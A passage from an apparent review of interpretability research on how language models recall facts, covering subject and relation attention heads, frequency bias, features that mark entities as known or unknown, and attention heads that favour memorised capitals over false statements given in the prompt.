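| Possible answer | From "Canada" | From "capital" | Sum | Sum with "capital" at a quarter strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Toronto | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5.25 |
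| hockey | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Madrid | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Toronto scores one point higher than Ottawa on the subject side, and Ottawa scores two points higher on the relation side when the relation signal is at full strength. Ottawa then leads by one point overall, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as Toronto. At a quarter strength, Toronto comes first and even "hockey" is close, although Canada's link with Ottawa is the same. Ottawa comes first only if the relation signal has more than half its full strength.

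Frequency can also cause the error even when the relation signal is at full strength. Suppose the score "Canada" gives each city is the natural logarithm of the number of documents that name both Canada and that city. In the invented corpus near the beginning, these counts were 4,000 for Toronto and 1,600 for Ottawa, which gives Toronto a lead of 0.92, close to the lead in the table. A relation signal that favors Ottawa by 2 can offset this lead as long as Toronto's count is less than e², or about 7.4, times Ottawa's. If Toronto appeared with Canada in 40,000 documents, its count would be 25 times Ottawa's, and Toronto would have the higher total score.

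This would explain both co-occurrence bias and the results of the overshadowing experiments, in which models neglected a single distinguishing word. But Chughtai and colleagues did not analyze such errors, so it is only a possible explanation. One could test it by measuring the relation heads' contributions on questions where the model wrongly names an object that often co-occurs with the subject, and then strengthening those contributions to see whether the model answers correctly.

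The same components may help explain why facts learned in one direction are hard to recall in the other. A subject head reads from the state of the name in the prompt and makes an object more likely in the output. Training the head to go from Tom Cruise to his mother doesn't give the model a component that starts from her name. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect and suggestive.

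### Marking a subject as known or unknown

The subject's contribution can also be weak. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features that distinguish subjects the model has facts about from subjects it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal state with a few active features out of many thousands, and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

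For each feature, they calculated

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and the reverse for features of unknown entities. They then selected the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, so that a feature for athletes alone would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the smaller model. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

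The researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them, but strengthening random features did not. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. These changes were very large, about twice the size of the state itself, so they show that the features can affect the model's answers but not how much they normally do. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

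The features also affect recall. Heads that extract facts attended less to unknown entities than to known ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to famous entities. In the Canada example, this would shrink the scores from "Canada". If they fell to a fifth of their original size, Ottawa would have 3.8 points, Madrid 3 and Toronto 2, so the second-highest score would belong to another capital instead of another Canadian city. A weak subject signal should therefore lead to common objects of the right type, and a weak relation signal to words that often appear with the subject, so the kind of error could show which signal has failed.

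Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe a default tendency to refuse, which "known entity" features suppress. They suggest that some false answers occur when these features suppress the refusal even though the model lacks the fact. This would be especially likely with a familiar name about which the model has stored few facts.

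A model can recognize a subject and still recall the wrong fact about it. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended the experiments beyond English and found shared entity features in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the entity features still affected that wrong answer.

None of this work establishes how often a model has to encounter a name before the name counts as known. Ferrando and colleagues define known entities by the model's answers, not by counts in the training text. Frequent names are probably more likely to activate the "known" feature, which is compatible with both accounts of recall. The feature can affect whether the model answers, but it doesn't determine which answer the model gives, because it carries no information about which object belongs with which relation.

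### Remembered capitals against false statements

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) relates counts in the training text to the behavior of a single attention head. The researchers gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could answer with the remembered city, Warsaw, or the one in the prompt. The researchers paired each of 248 countries with every capital except its own to make 62,992 prompts. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models and counted names in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data.

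Models gave the remembered capital more often when the country was common in the Pile. The results were similar when the researchers sorted countries by how often they co-occur with their capitals. As models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters, they relied more on memory, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones. As in the corpus studies, the effects of these counts can't be separated from each other or from the effect of how often the text states the fact.

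More surprisingly, models were less likely to repeat the false city in the prompt when that city was common. They repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favored common objects. One possible reason is that the models link Beijing to China more strongly than Palikir to Micronesia, and this stronger link conflicts with the claim that Beijing is the capital of Poland. Differences between the countries can't explain the result, because the researchers paired every country with every city.

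They then looked for attention heads that promote one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they chose one "memory head" and multiplied its output by −0.7. The model then gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorized capital 4% of the time. This result doesn't show that recall depends on this head alone, because the negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of only removing it. Strengthening memory was harder than weakening it, and the method did not always work well on other tasks. The head seemed to promote geographic information in general, so it is unclear whether it selects the capital or only promotes places linked with the country.

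In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied the same conflict with 10,000 facts from CounterFact. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small followed the false statement in 96% of cases, though the word "Redefine" practically instructs it to. The false answer began to score higher than the true one after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, and attention contributed more to the difference than the MLPs did.

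Their most relevant finding for the memory head is that the heads favoring the true answer worked mainly by lowering the false answer's score, not by raising the true answer's. Yu and colleagues chose their heads by the difference between the two scores, which increases either way. A head that suppresses "London" when it appears in the prompt would therefore look like one that recalls "Warsaw". Measuring the two scores separately for common and rare countries would show whether frequency strengthens recall of the fact or resistance to a false statement.
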